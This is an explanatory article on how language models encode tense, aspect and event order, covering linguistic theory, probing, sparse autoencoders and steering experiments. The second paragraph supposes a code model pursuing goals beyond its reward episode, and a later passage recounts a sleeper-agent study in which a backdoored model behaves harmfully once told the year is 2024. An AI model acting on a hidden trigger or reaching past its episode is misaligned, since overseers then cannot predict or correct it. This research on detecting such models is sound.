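# How language models represent tense, aspect and the order of events

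## What are tense, aspect and event order, and how is a model tested for them?

"The code works" and "the code will keep working" make claims about different periods of time. Languages mark such differences with tense, which places a situation before, at or after the moment of speech, and aspect, which presents it as complete, under way or lasting. They also have words that show the order of events. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to handle all of these by predicting text. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these networks. They try to find out how the models represent these distinctions and whether the models use those representations when generating text.

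Developers often train a model to write code by rewarding results within a limited period called an episode, such as whether the code passes its tests when the task ends. A model with separate internal representations of code that works and code that keeps working could, in principle, come to aim at either. If it aimed at code that keeps working, it would have a reason to influence what happens after the episode, even though its reward no longer depends on it.

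### Tense

In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed describing tense with three times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) explains, the speech time S is when someone utters the sentence, the event time E is when the event happens, and the reference time R is the point from which the speaker looks at the event. Reichenbach added R because S and E alone can't distinguish sentences such as "the team shipped the code" and "the team had shipped the code". Both put the shipping before the moment of speech, but they don't mean the same thing.

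Let the reference time be a Friday. In "on Friday the team shipped the code", the shipping happens on Friday and the speaker talks about it later, so E and R coincide and both precede S. In "by Friday the team had shipped the code", the speaker again looks back at Friday, but the shipping was already over by then, and the order is E, then R, then S. In "by Friday the team will have shipped the code", Friday still lies ahead, and the speaker looks back from it at a shipping that is also still to come: S, then E, then R. (This last sentence would also be true if it turned out that the team had shipped before anyone spoke, so the order of S and E is looser than the notation suggests.)

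The scheme also distinguishes "shipped" from "has shipped". In the present perfect, E comes before R, and R coincides with S, so the speaker views a past event from the present and implies that it still matters. This is why "I have lost my watch" sounds odd when followed by "but I have found it again", while "yesterday I lost my watch" does not. The linguist Bernard Comrie pointed out that Reichenbach's single reference time cannot account for some forms, such as "Sam would have worked".

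### The English grid

Tense locates a situation relative to the utterance or to another situation, whereas aspect concerns the time inside the situation, as Friedrich, Xue and Palmer (2022), in *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect*, put it. Grammatical aspect is the part that English marks on the verb. The simple form presents a situation as a whole, the progressive presents it as in progress, and the perfect presents it as completed but still relevant at the reference time. The perfect progressive combines the last two. With three tenses this makes twelve forms, which Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, illustrate with a woman driving her car. With a team shipping its code they look like this:

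| | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | ships | shipped | will ship |
| Progressive | is shipping | was shipping | will be shipping |
| Perfect | has shipped | had shipped | will have shipped |
| Perfect progressive | has been shipping | had been shipping | will have been shipping |

Few languages are this regular, and Klerings and colleagues chose English for that reason. Mandarin Chinese has no tense endings and expresses time by other means, so a result about English verbs may not hold for other languages. Even in English, the right-hand column is disputed. Many linguists deny that "will" is a pure tense, because it can also express willingness, as in "he will go swimming in dangerous water". Experimenters mostly count "will" as the future tense anyway.

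### Endpoints and states

Grammatical aspect is the speaker's choice of how to present a situation. Other aspectual information comes from the verb and its object. Running has no natural endpoint, whereas building a gazebo ends when the gazebo is finished. Linguists call a description telic if it has a built-in endpoint and atelic if it doesn't.

In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted English verbs into states, activities, accomplishments and achievements. In *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)*, Filip (2021) reviews the grammatical tests that separate these classes. One test is whether a description goes naturally with "for an hour" or with "in an hour".

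| Class | Examples | "for an hour" | "in an hour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | know the answer, believe | yes | only if it means that the state began after an hour |
| Activity | run, push a cart | yes | only if it means that the activity began after an hour |
| Accomplishment | build a house, draw a circle | no | yes |
| Achievement | reach the summit, win a race | no | yes |

The test works because "for" gives the length of a situation that is much the same throughout, while "in" gives the time taken to reach an endpoint. Someone who ran for an hour also ran for the first half of it. If Sam took ten minutes to draw a circle, he had not drawn it after five. Accomplishments and achievements both have an endpoint, so these phrases do not separate them, but the progressive usually does. "Kim was assembling a desk" describes a process leading to an endpoint, while "Bill is noticing that Mary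 has dyed her hair" is odd because no such process comes before noticing. States also resist the progressive ("Sam is knowing the answer").

All these tests have exceptions, and Filip warns that they pick out overlapping clusters of verbs. For example, one can say that Sam drew a circle bit by bit for ten minutes and never completed it. In "and then suddenly I knew!", the state verb "know" describes an instant.

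The class also depends on more than the verb. Friedrich and colleagues contrast swimming in the lake, which is atelic, with swimming across the lake, which is telic. They also note that "make" describes an event in "she is making a cake" and a state in "she makes a great host". "Work" likewise describes an activity when a person works all morning, but a state when code works, because being functional holds without change and has no endpoint of its own.

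Telicity is easy to confuse with boundedness, and some authors use the two words interchangeably. A sentence is bounded if it presents the situation as having reached a limit in time, whatever verb describes it, so "She ran for an hour" is bounded although running is atelic. "She was building a gazebo" is unbounded although building a gazebo is telic, and she may never have finished it.

Events can also leave states behind. In 1988, Marc Moens and Mark Steedman divided an event into a preparation, a culmination and a consequent state. "The engineer fixed the code" covers some work, the moment of success and a state in which the code works. Persistence is whether that state continues after someone has asserted it. The past tense and telicity of "fixed" don't show whether the code still works.

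### Time reference and the order of events

A sentence's time reference, the time it is about, usually matches the tense of its verb, but the two can differ. "The train departs at five o'clock tomorrow" and the clause "if it works tomorrow" both use a present-tense verb to refer to the future. The present progressive can do the same, as in "I am going to Paris". The simple present can also describe a habit, as in "John walks", which may be true while John is asleep. Sentences like these help experimenters distinguish the effect of verb form from the effect of time reference.

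Event order, the order in which things happened, can also differ from text order, the order in which the text mentions them. "The tests passed after the engineer patched the bug" mentions the later event first. So does "The tests failed. The engineer had changed a setting", where only the past perfect signals that the change came earlier. If both verbs were in the simple past, most readers would take the change to be a response to the failure. Friedrich and colleagues explain this reading by noting that descriptions of events move a story forward in time, while descriptions of states often supply its background. In "The tests failed. The server was down", the second sentence describes a state that held while the tests were failing, so readers don't take it as the next thing that happened.

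Events can be ordered in time without dates or durations. The philosopher Hans Kamp, building on an idea of Bertrand Russell's, showed how to construct a timeline from events and two relations between them, "precedes" and "overlaps". His axioms require, among other things, that no two events precede each other, that an event never precede one it overlaps, and that any two events either overlap or stand in some order. An instant is then a set of events that all overlap one another, to which no other event can be added without breaking that condition. Suppose that a test run precedes a code review and that a server outage overlaps both. The test run and the outage form one instant, and the outage and the review form another. The first instant is earlier because the test run precedes the review. A model could therefore represent the whole order of a story without representing dates or durations,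 and an experiment that tested only for dates would miss that order.

### Looking inside a model

The simplest way to test a model, and the one benchmarks use, is to give it a text and check whether it prefers the right verb form or can answer a question about what happened first. These tests measure what the model does, but a correct answer can come from a grasp of the situation or from familiar patterns of phrasing, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

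Researchers also record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and sometimes change them. They need the model's weights (its learned parameters) to do this, so most published evidence comes from models whose developers have released the weights. These models typically have about 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the findings may not hold for larger or newer systems.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs into the thousands. This starting vector, the embedding, depends only on the token itself. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues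 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) for the vectors after the attention step alone. Each layer adds something to what is already there. The vector for a given token at a given layer is its activation.

In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation for "works" can therefore contain information about "tomorrow" in "tomorrow it works", but not in "if it works tomorrow", where "tomorrow" comes later. An experimenter who wants to know what time a model takes a sentence to be about has to consider this when choosing which token's activation to examine.

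*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea of probing, which is to train a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. A linear probe is a simple classifier of this kind. To probe for tense, researchers collect sentences labeled past, present or future, run the model on them and store the activations h from one layer. They then fit a weight matrix W and a constant b so that W·h + b gives the highest score to the right label. They test the probe on sentences it was not trained on, and compare layers to find where in the model tense is easiest to read.

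Such a probe picks out a feature direction, a direction in the space of activations along which a property such as "past" varies. A quicker way to find one is to subtract the average activation for present sentences from the average for past sentences. Both methods assume that the model stores the property along a straight line. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples.

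Probes find only properties that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z lists how active each feature is and D turns that list back into an activation. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total activity, which pushes most features to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, for instance "past-tense verb". The name is a hypothesis about what the feature does. Features can also duplicate one another, or a specific feature can absorb a general one, so a failure to find a "future" feature does not show that the model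 lacks such a representation.

Researchers use steering to test whether a feature direction affects what a model writes. While the model runs, they replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and the number α sets the strength. If adding a "past" direction makes the model write "the team shipped" instead of "the team ships", the direction influences the choice of tense.

Researchers can also restore corrupted activations to learn where in the network the relevant information is. They first run the model on an intact text, such as "Yesterday the team", and save its activations. They then corrupt the input, for example by adding random noise to the vector for "yesterday", so that the model no longer prefers "shipped" as the next word. Finally, they rerun the model on the corrupted input, restoring one saved activation at a time, each for a particular token and layer. If the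 preference for "shipped" returns, the restored activation carried enough information to bring it back.

### Information present and information used

A probe that reads tense correctly from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model represents tense. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes two other explanations that researchers have to rule out. The information may be in the activations without affecting the model's output, or the probe itself may have reconstructed the property from other cues.

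A model's activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. In some of the synthetic datasets in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the probed property was random noise that could not have helped the model with its task. Probes still recovered it from the activations well above chance. Networks with less capacity carried less of this information, although they did the main task about equally well. The experiment used a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, but if the pattern carries over, present-day models have a great deal of room for information they never use.

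The other explanation is a particular worry with tense, because English marks tense with words. The probes of Klerings and colleagues had F1 scores above 0.9 at the embedding layer, where no token has yet received anything from its neighbours. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.) The probes worked on the sum of a sentence's token vectors, and a sum that includes "will" differs from one that includes "drove". A high score deeper in the network may therefore mean only that the words can still be identified there. Similarly, a probe that distinguishes "the code works" from "the code will keep working" may have detected only the word "keep".

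A common control, from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train probes on the same kind of activations with random labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that reached 95% on real labels and 60% on random ones would have a selectivity of 35 points, while one that reached 90% on random labels could evidently memorise almost anything. This control identifies probes that memorise, but not probes that merely detect the word "will". Random labels do not correlate with "will", so such a probe scores low on them and its selectivity looks excellent. Research on tense therefore needs further comparisons. The score at the embedding layer can serve as a baseline, and sentences such as "the train departs tomorrow" can show whether the probe responds to the word "will" or to future time.

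A 2024 safety experiment, recounted by Barez and colleagues, shows that a probe may not detect what its name suggests. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, the model might behave normally when told the year is 2023 but harmfully when told it is 2024. They computed a direction in the model's activations from the difference between "yes" and "no" as answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This direction ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. They attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe therefore works as an alarm, but its accuracy is little evidence that the direction represents danger.

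Interventions provide the evidence that probes cannot. In amnesic probing, researchers delete what the probe has found by subtracting from each activation its component along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If the model then does worse at a task, it was relying on something that the deletion removed. Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method, found that deleting a property that a probe detects accurately does not always have a large effect on the model's predictions. But when Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the singular–plural distinction from the activations of BERT, an earlier transformer, the model became clearly worse at choosing verb forms.

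Results from deletion and steering also need careful interpretation. If a model performs as well after information is deleted, it may still have used that information before, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information. Steering may alter several features at once or push the model along a pathway that it does not normally use. A steering direction that works in one model or on one kind of text may also fail on another.

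Millière uses a stricter standard, based on philosophical theories of representation. A pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, if the model uses that information to succeed at a task, and if the pattern can also be wrong. A successful probe is evidence that the pattern carries the information, and a drop in performance after deletion is evidence that the model uses it. Evidence that the pattern can be wrong comes from cases where the model fails and a small correction repairs the failure. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues found such evidence for grammatical number in 2018. When a network was about to choose the wrong verb form, they shifted its activations towards the reading that the probe should have given, and the network's accuracy improved. The counterpart for tense would be a model that takes "the code had worked" to mean that the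 code works now, but answers correctly once researchers move the activation towards "past".

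## Where does a model encode English tense and aspect, and can they be changed there?

Older language systems gave each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence, and arithmetic on those vectors could capture tense. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), taking the vector for "did", subtracting the one for "do" and adding the one for "go" gives a vector whose nearest word is "went". *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) proposed probing whole-sentence vectors for properties such as the tense of the main verb.

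Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that transformers sometimes form a verb's past tense by adding a vector in their MLP layers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested the change from present to past as one of its tasks. *The Same But Different* (2024) identified an attention head in Qwen, a multilingual model, that is often active when the model forms an English past tense but not in the matching Chinese task.

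These experiments mostly compared past with present and looked at a single word of output. But English can use several words to express one combination of tense and aspect, as in "will have been shipping". Klerings and colleagues studied all twelve combinations in full sentences, using two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained probes for tense and aspect, computed a direction for each tense and each aspect, and added those directions to the activations while the models generated text.

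### Reading tense and aspect from the activations

Each training sentence had to have exactly one tense and one aspect, so the researchers kept 692 single-verb sentences from PropBank, a corpus that labels verbs for tense and aspect. Most of the available sentences were in the simple aspect, and some combinations of tense and aspect had fewer than ten examples. The researchers had GPT-4o write more, which brought the total to 1,543, more than half of them synthetic. They then removed sentences from the common classes, leaving 348 for each tense and 261 for each aspect. The 281 test sentences came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models.

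To get one vector per sentence, they added up the activations of its N tokens and divided by √N:

h_agg = (1/√N) Σ hᵢ.

They trained separate probes at every layer. In both models the best probes reached an F1 score of 1.0 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. For the twelve combinations of tense and aspect, the best scores were 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Qwen.

Much of this success requires no grammar, as the high scores at the embedding layer already suggested. At that layer, a linear probe's score for a class such as "future" is

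w · h_agg = (1/√N) Σ w · e(xᵢ),

up to a constant, where e(xᵢ) is the fixed vector of token xᵢ and w holds the probe's weights. Each token adds its own amount to the score, whatever stands next to it, so shuffling the words would change nothing. The scores rose in later layers, especially for the twelve combinations, which often depend on several words together.

The last token of a sentence shows more clearly what the layers add. That token is usually a full stop, which has the same embedding in every sentence and so starts with no information about tense. Anything a probe finds there in a later layer must have come from earlier words through attention. Probes on the last token did almost as well as probes on the whole sentence, but only in the earlier middle layers. Both models therefore pass information about tense and aspect to tokens that don't express either.

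In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed single words in 25 models, including these two, for inflection, the change in a word's form that marks features such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout the network, 0.4 to 0.6 higher than probes with random labels. The identity of the word became harder to read with depth, so late in the network it was easier to tell that "jumped" was a past form than that it was a form of "jump". Part of this gap may be because there are far more verbs than endings to tell apart, and many verbs are rare.

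### Computing a direction for each tense

To find the directions, Klerings and colleagues adapted a method from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the idea that all members of a class, such as the past-tense verbs "drove" and "jumped", should have nearly the same value along the class's direction, and that this value should be far from zero.

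Let μ be the mean activation of the past-tense sentences and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around that mean. Along a direction v, the mean lies at v·μ and the variance is vᵀΣv. A good direction makes the ratio

(v·μ)² / (vᵀΣv)

as large as possible. At the maximum the derivative with respect to v is zero, which requires Σv to be a multiple of μ. The best direction is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Dividing by its length gives the unit vector

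u = Σ⁻¹μ / ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and four past-tense sentences had the activations (14, 5), (14, 3), (10, 5) and (10, 3). Their mean is (12, 4). The first coordinate always differs from its mean by 2 and the second by 1, so the variances are 4 and 1. The two coordinates vary independently, so multiplying the mean by Σ⁻¹ divides each of its coordinates by that coordinate's variance, which gives (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The mean points mostly along the first coordinate, but the method gives that coordinate less weight because the sentences differ more in it.

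The method also multiplies the unit vector u by the projection of the class mean onto it, so that the vector's length reflects how strongly the class is expressed in that direction. Here the projection is 0.6 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 10.4, which gives the scaled vector (6.24, 8.32). Klerings and colleagues used the scaled vectors to study the geometry and the unit vectors to steer the model.

Σ has no ordinary inverse for Llama's real activations, which have 4,096 coordinates, because 348 sentences cannot vary in that many independent ways. The researchers therefore used the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ only within the directions in which the sentences vary.

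Park and colleagues built the method for the vectors with which a model scores candidate next words, and they explicitly set aside the inner layers. It also handled only concepts that a single token can express, a limitation noted in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). Klerings and colleagues applied it to inner layers and to forms that span several tokens. The original theorems don't cover this use, so the evidence for the directions has to come from the effects of adding them to a running model.

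### How separate are tense and aspect?

Plotted along these directions, Qwen's activations form three clusters for tense and four for aspect. Class membership accounts for 72% of the variance in the tense plot and 70% in the aspect plot, compared with 63% and 62% in Llama. All of these figures come from layer 0, the embedding layer, so they describe sums of word vectors, and sentences with "will" form a cluster before any later layer has processed them.

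To compare tense with aspect, Klerings and colleagues used the difference between the "future" and "past" vectors as a tense contrast, and the difference between the "progressive" and "perfect" vectors as an aspect contrast. The two contrasts had a cosine similarity of 0.02, which means they were nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 89 degrees. They concluded that the models represent tense and aspect largely independently.

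Two unrelated directions would give much the same result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues, notes that the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero and typically deviates from it by about 1/√n. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions that is 0.016, so chance alone could easily produce a cosine of 0.02. The critique also applied the original method to categories that should not be perpendicular. Joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, came out nearly perpendicular, and so did categories made of random objects. Part of that effect comes from a rescaling step specific to Park and colleagues' setting, but random vectors are nearly perpendicular in any model with this many dimensions.

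A single cosine also covers only one of several possible contrasts. Averaged over all pairs of tense and aspect contrasts, at the layers where steering worked best, the cosine was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. The Qwen value is about seven times the random baseline but still corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. These measurements rule out a strong overlap between tense and aspect, but they don't show that training arranged the two at right angles. Showing that would require comparing the tense and aspect contrasts with contrasts computed in the same way from arbitrary groupings of the same sentences, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

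### Steering whole sentences

Klerings and colleagues steered at one layer at a time. At every step of generation they changed the activation h of the most recent token, in one of three ways:

- target addition: h + αt
- target addition with source subtraction: h + αt − αs
- target addition with projection subtraction: h + αt − (h·s)s

Here t is the unit vector of the desired tense or aspect, s is the unit vector of the current one, and α sets the strength. The two kinds of subtraction can give very different results. Suppose s is the "present" direction, h has a component of 4 along it, α is 15, and t is perpendicular to s. Source subtraction subtracts 15 from that component and leaves −11, whereas projection subtraction subtracts 4 and leaves zero.

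The steering experiments used three tasks. In the random sentence task, the model answered one of 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:". In the repetition task, it saw two sentences, each followed by a copy, and then had to copy a third. In the temporal translation task, the two examples changed tense or aspect, for instance from "Paul has been visiting the school" to "Paul has visited the school", and the model had to change a third sentence in the same way. Steering is harder in the repetition and translation tasks because the examples in the prompt favour a different verb form from the steering target.

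To judge the results, the researchers fed each output back into the model without steering and used their probes to label its tense and aspect. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had used the same procedure in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, which studied features that several languages share. An output counted as degenerate if it had no verb or repeated itself too much. Efficacy is the share of outputs that have the desired property and are not degenerate. Selectivity is the share that meet this condition and also keep the other property unchanged. It is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe. For example, if the target is the past tense, 70 of 100 outputs are in the past tense and not degenerate, and 45 of those 70 keep their original aspect, then efficacy is 70% and selectivity is 45%.

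For random sentences, the best settings were as follows:

| | Llama, tense | Llama, aspect | Qwen, tense | Qwen, aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 94% | 66% | 96% | 51% |
| Best layer | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Strength α | 5 | 15 | 100 | 150 |

The researchers searched over all layers and many strengths and reported the best result, so these percentages show what steering can achieve after tuning. They also include sentences that already had the target tense or aspect. If the scores average evenly over all three tenses and all four aspects, doing nothing would score about 33% for tense and 25% for aspect. On that assumption, and if steering did no harm where the form was already right, it changed over 90% of the sentences that needed a new tense but only about 35% (Qwen) to 55% (Llama) of those that needed a new aspect.

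In the repetition and translation tasks, the researchers left out sentences that already had the target form, so a method that did nothing would score zero. Results ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen. The study doesn't explain why aspect is harder, but one possible reason is that it more often requires several coordinated choices. Changing "he drives" to "he has been driving" requires three correct words in a row, while changing it to "he drove" requires one.

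The best layers for steering come well after the first layer where a probe can read tense. In Llama, they were layers 11 to 13 for tense across all three tasks, and 14 to 19 for aspect. In Qwen, nearly all were between layers 20 and 24. Li and Subramani found that in some models, including the Qwen2.5 family, a few dimensions with very large values dominate the middle layers, and that steering works less well there even though probes remain accurate. This may be why Qwen's best layers come so late. Qwen also needed much higher steering strengths, which Klerings and colleagues attribute to its larger activations overall.

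Source subtraction made things worse by an average of 4 points in Llama and 12.5 in Qwen, and projection subtraction reversed most of that loss. Selectivity averaged below 50%. This is partly because selectivity can never exceed efficacy, so where steering aspect works 18% of the time, selectivity is at most 18%. But the researchers also report that steering one property often changed the other. Park and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a direction represents a concept only if adding it leaves unchanged the probability of every other concept that can vary independently. The tense directions do not meet this standard for aspect, even though the two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular. Directions that are perpendicular at the steering layer can still have overlapping effects, because later layers can combine them.

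### Topic shifts and timing

Steering also changed what the sentences were about. Without steering, Llama responded to a request for a sentence by writing about the sun setting over the ocean. Steered towards the present, it wrote in the voice of a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for ten years, and two other prompts also yielded 25-year-olds describing themselves. Steering towards the future produced sentences about new policies in schools and a trip to buy milk. The "present" direction evidently affects more than the verb form. It may reflect other features typical of present-tense sentences in the training set, or it may push the model towards a kind of text in which the present tense is common.

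Klerings and colleagues measured these shifts with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. Steered and unsteered outputs scored 0.56 on average for random sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for temporal translation. The examples in the prompt seem to limit changes in content. Even with those examples, an output can count as a success and still mean something else. When Llama had to copy "He has thought about this" under steering towards the past, it wrote "He had not thought about anything else." The tense changed from present to past and the aspect stayed perfect, so the sentence satisfies the definitions of both efficacy and selectivity.

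Some of the damage comes from steering at every step. In a small follow-up with three examples per task, the researchers varied the place at which they added the direction. These are Llama's outputs when they steered towards the past:

| Where they added "past" | Task: copy "It is snowing." | Task: put "It was snowing." into the present |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
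| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Most recent token at every step | It was a day… | It was a year… |

A model chooses each word from the activation of the token before it, so steering at "It" can turn "is" into "was", but steering at "is" comes too late to change that verb. Steering only the last verb token in the prompt fails because the other verb tokens still carry the original tense, and the model can still attend to them. Changing the prompt never worked in the translation task, where the model has to convert the tense rather than just copy it. Steering at every step, as in the main experiments, made the sentence drift off topic. The topic shifts in those experiments may therefore overstate how much unrelated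 content the direction carries, although three examples per task are too few to be sure.

### Is the structure human-like?

Klerings and colleagues conclude that models encode tense and aspect in "structurally organized, human-like ways". The geometry is weak evidence for this, because the categories came from the labels, and the critique of Park and colleagues found that even nonsense categories form tidy, well-separated shapes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) shows, for hierarchies of nouns, that much of the orderly geometry in language models also appears in simple word vectors and follows from how often words occur near one another. The perfect progressive would allow a better test, because it combines the perfect and the progressive. If a model represents aspect as grammarians describe it, adding the "perfect" and "progressive"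 directions should turn "she drives" into "she has been driving". Klerings and colleagues treated the perfect progressive as a separate fourth class and did not try this.

The probes used to classify the steered text were trained on the same sentences as the directions, so if the present-tense sentences had some other trait in common, both could reflect it. This is a smaller problem for tense, because a probe that merely recognises "will" and "was" is good enough to tell which tense a finished sentence is in. It is more serious for aspect, because the probes were trained on sentences with one verb, while the steered outputs often have several. The sentence about the vegetarian, for example, mixes a simple present ("I am") with the perfect ("has been"), so no single aspect label fits it. The researchers read through sample outputs themselves, but they report no independent count of successes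 by human annotators.

Still, the steering shows that adding a tense direction at a middle or late layer changes the verbs that both models write, often against the pattern in the prompt. Probing alone could not have shown this. Klerings and colleagues' test is also stricter than that of Li and Subramani, who steered from "-ed" to "-ing" by adding the difference between the two averages to an activation, then used a probe to classify that same activation. The probe's classification was almost bound to change, whether or not the model would have written anything different.

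We don't yet know whether the models use these directions when nobody is steering them. A deletion test would help answer this. Projection subtraction comes close, since it removes the component along the original tense, but the researchers always added the target direction at the same time. Their results therefore don't show what a model does when it only loses its "past" component.

Work from 2026 extends the steering result to other models, though there appears to be no direct replication yet. Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions for 104 linguistic phenomena, including tense and aspect, in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Steering along a secret selection of these directions gave generated text a watermark, a hidden statistical signature that identifies its source. A detector found the watermark in every text, at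 a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%, and a separate model that scores writing quality rated the text only slightly lower than before, which suggests that gentle grammatical steering need not ruin a text. In the larger model, each phenomenon was typically spread over 5 to 15 weak features, so looking for one "past tense" feature may miss most of the signal. The main results pool many phenomena, however, so they don't show how often tense itself changed. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, in *TenseLoC*, located and steered tense in Llama-3.1 8B across eight languages.

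All of Klerings and colleagues' training sentences have one verb and one combination of tense and aspect. This excludes examples like "The tests failed. The engineer had changed a setting", where the order of events depends on the contrast between two verb forms. It also means that verb form and time mostly agree. In sentences like "she drove her car", both the verb form and the event are past, so a direction for past verb forms and a direction for past time would have passed the researchers' tests about equally well. The researchers mention "Tomorrow I leave for Paris", a present-tense sentence about the future, as a case with fuzzy boundaries, and they leave words such as "yesterday" to future work.

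## Is tense encoded as time or as word form?

A feature direction labeled "past" or "future" might track particular words and endings, such as "will" and "-ed". It might track a grammatical tense, however a given language marks it. Or it might track the time of the event itself.

Comparing languages helps to show whether a feature encodes time or word form. French adds a suffix to form the future ("parlera", will speak), English puts a separate word before the verb, and Thai verbs never change their form. A feature that works in all three languages cannot be detecting English spelling. Comparing verbs with other expressions of time also helps. A feature for past time should respond to "yesterday" as well as to "-ed", and a feature for future time should respond to "the train departs tomorrow". A feature for grammatical tense could work in many languages and still fail this second test.

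### Features shared between languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across languages in two open-weight models with 8 billion parameters each: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each language and grammatical property, such as tense in Turkish, on activations from the middle layer. The labels came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts. They also trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to each probe's output and kept the 32 most influential features per probe.

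The overlap between two languages is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the French and Turkish lists each had 32 features and shared 21, the overlap would be 21 / (32 + 32 − 21), or 49%. The highest overlap the researchers found for any grammatical property was about 50%. Lists for different properties, such as singular number and masculine gender, overlapped by 13.9% on average, so some features matter for almost everything, but too few to explain an overlap of 50%.

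The researchers then deleted every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. When they deleted only the most widely shared quarter of those features, it fell to 64%. These averages cover all the grammatical properties, not just tense. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had picked the features for their influence on the probes.

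Their translation experiment is more informative because it measures what the model writes. They used pairs such as "When Mary is in the bed, she sleeps" and "When Mary was in the bed, she slept", and similar pairs in French, German and Turkish. While the model translated a sentence, they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. They then used probes to check whether the translation's tense had flipped. With 64 examples in each setting, changing one feature was often enough to flip a property, and other properties rarely changed. But for some properties, changing one feature was often not enough, and they had to tune the strength by property and by language.

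Turkish is unrelated to the other three languages and marks the past with its own suffix, as in "hastadır" ("is ill") and "hastaydı" ("was ill"). If the same feature changes the tense in both Turkish and English, it can't depend on English spelling. This is good evidence for a grammatical tense that several languages share. It is weak evidence about time, because the labels describe verb forms, and in these sentences the form and the time agree. The tense results also exclude Chinese, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which were among the 23 languages but have no tense endings on their verbs.

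### Languages without tense

Mandarin is a harder test because the same verb phrase can refer to the present or the past. For example, "zai jiaban" can mean "is working overtime" or, after "when I went to see him", "was working overtime". In *Are Neural Networks Extracting Linguistic Properties or Memorizing Training Data?*, Li and Wisniewski (2021) compared Mandarin with French using a multilingual version of BERT. They labelled each of 174,347 Mandarin sentences with the tense of its French counterpart. Only 16% of the Mandarin sentences contained an explicit marker of time.

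| Method | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen cues, without BERT | 73% | – |
| BERT's activations, unchanged | 71% | 82% |
| BERT, trained further on the task | 77% | 94% |

The percentages are the share of labels that were correct. Two thirds of the sentences were in the present, so a program that always answered "present" would score about 67%. BERT's unchanged activations therefore improved very little on that score for Chinese, and did slightly worse than a list of cues such as "yesterday" and the particle "le".

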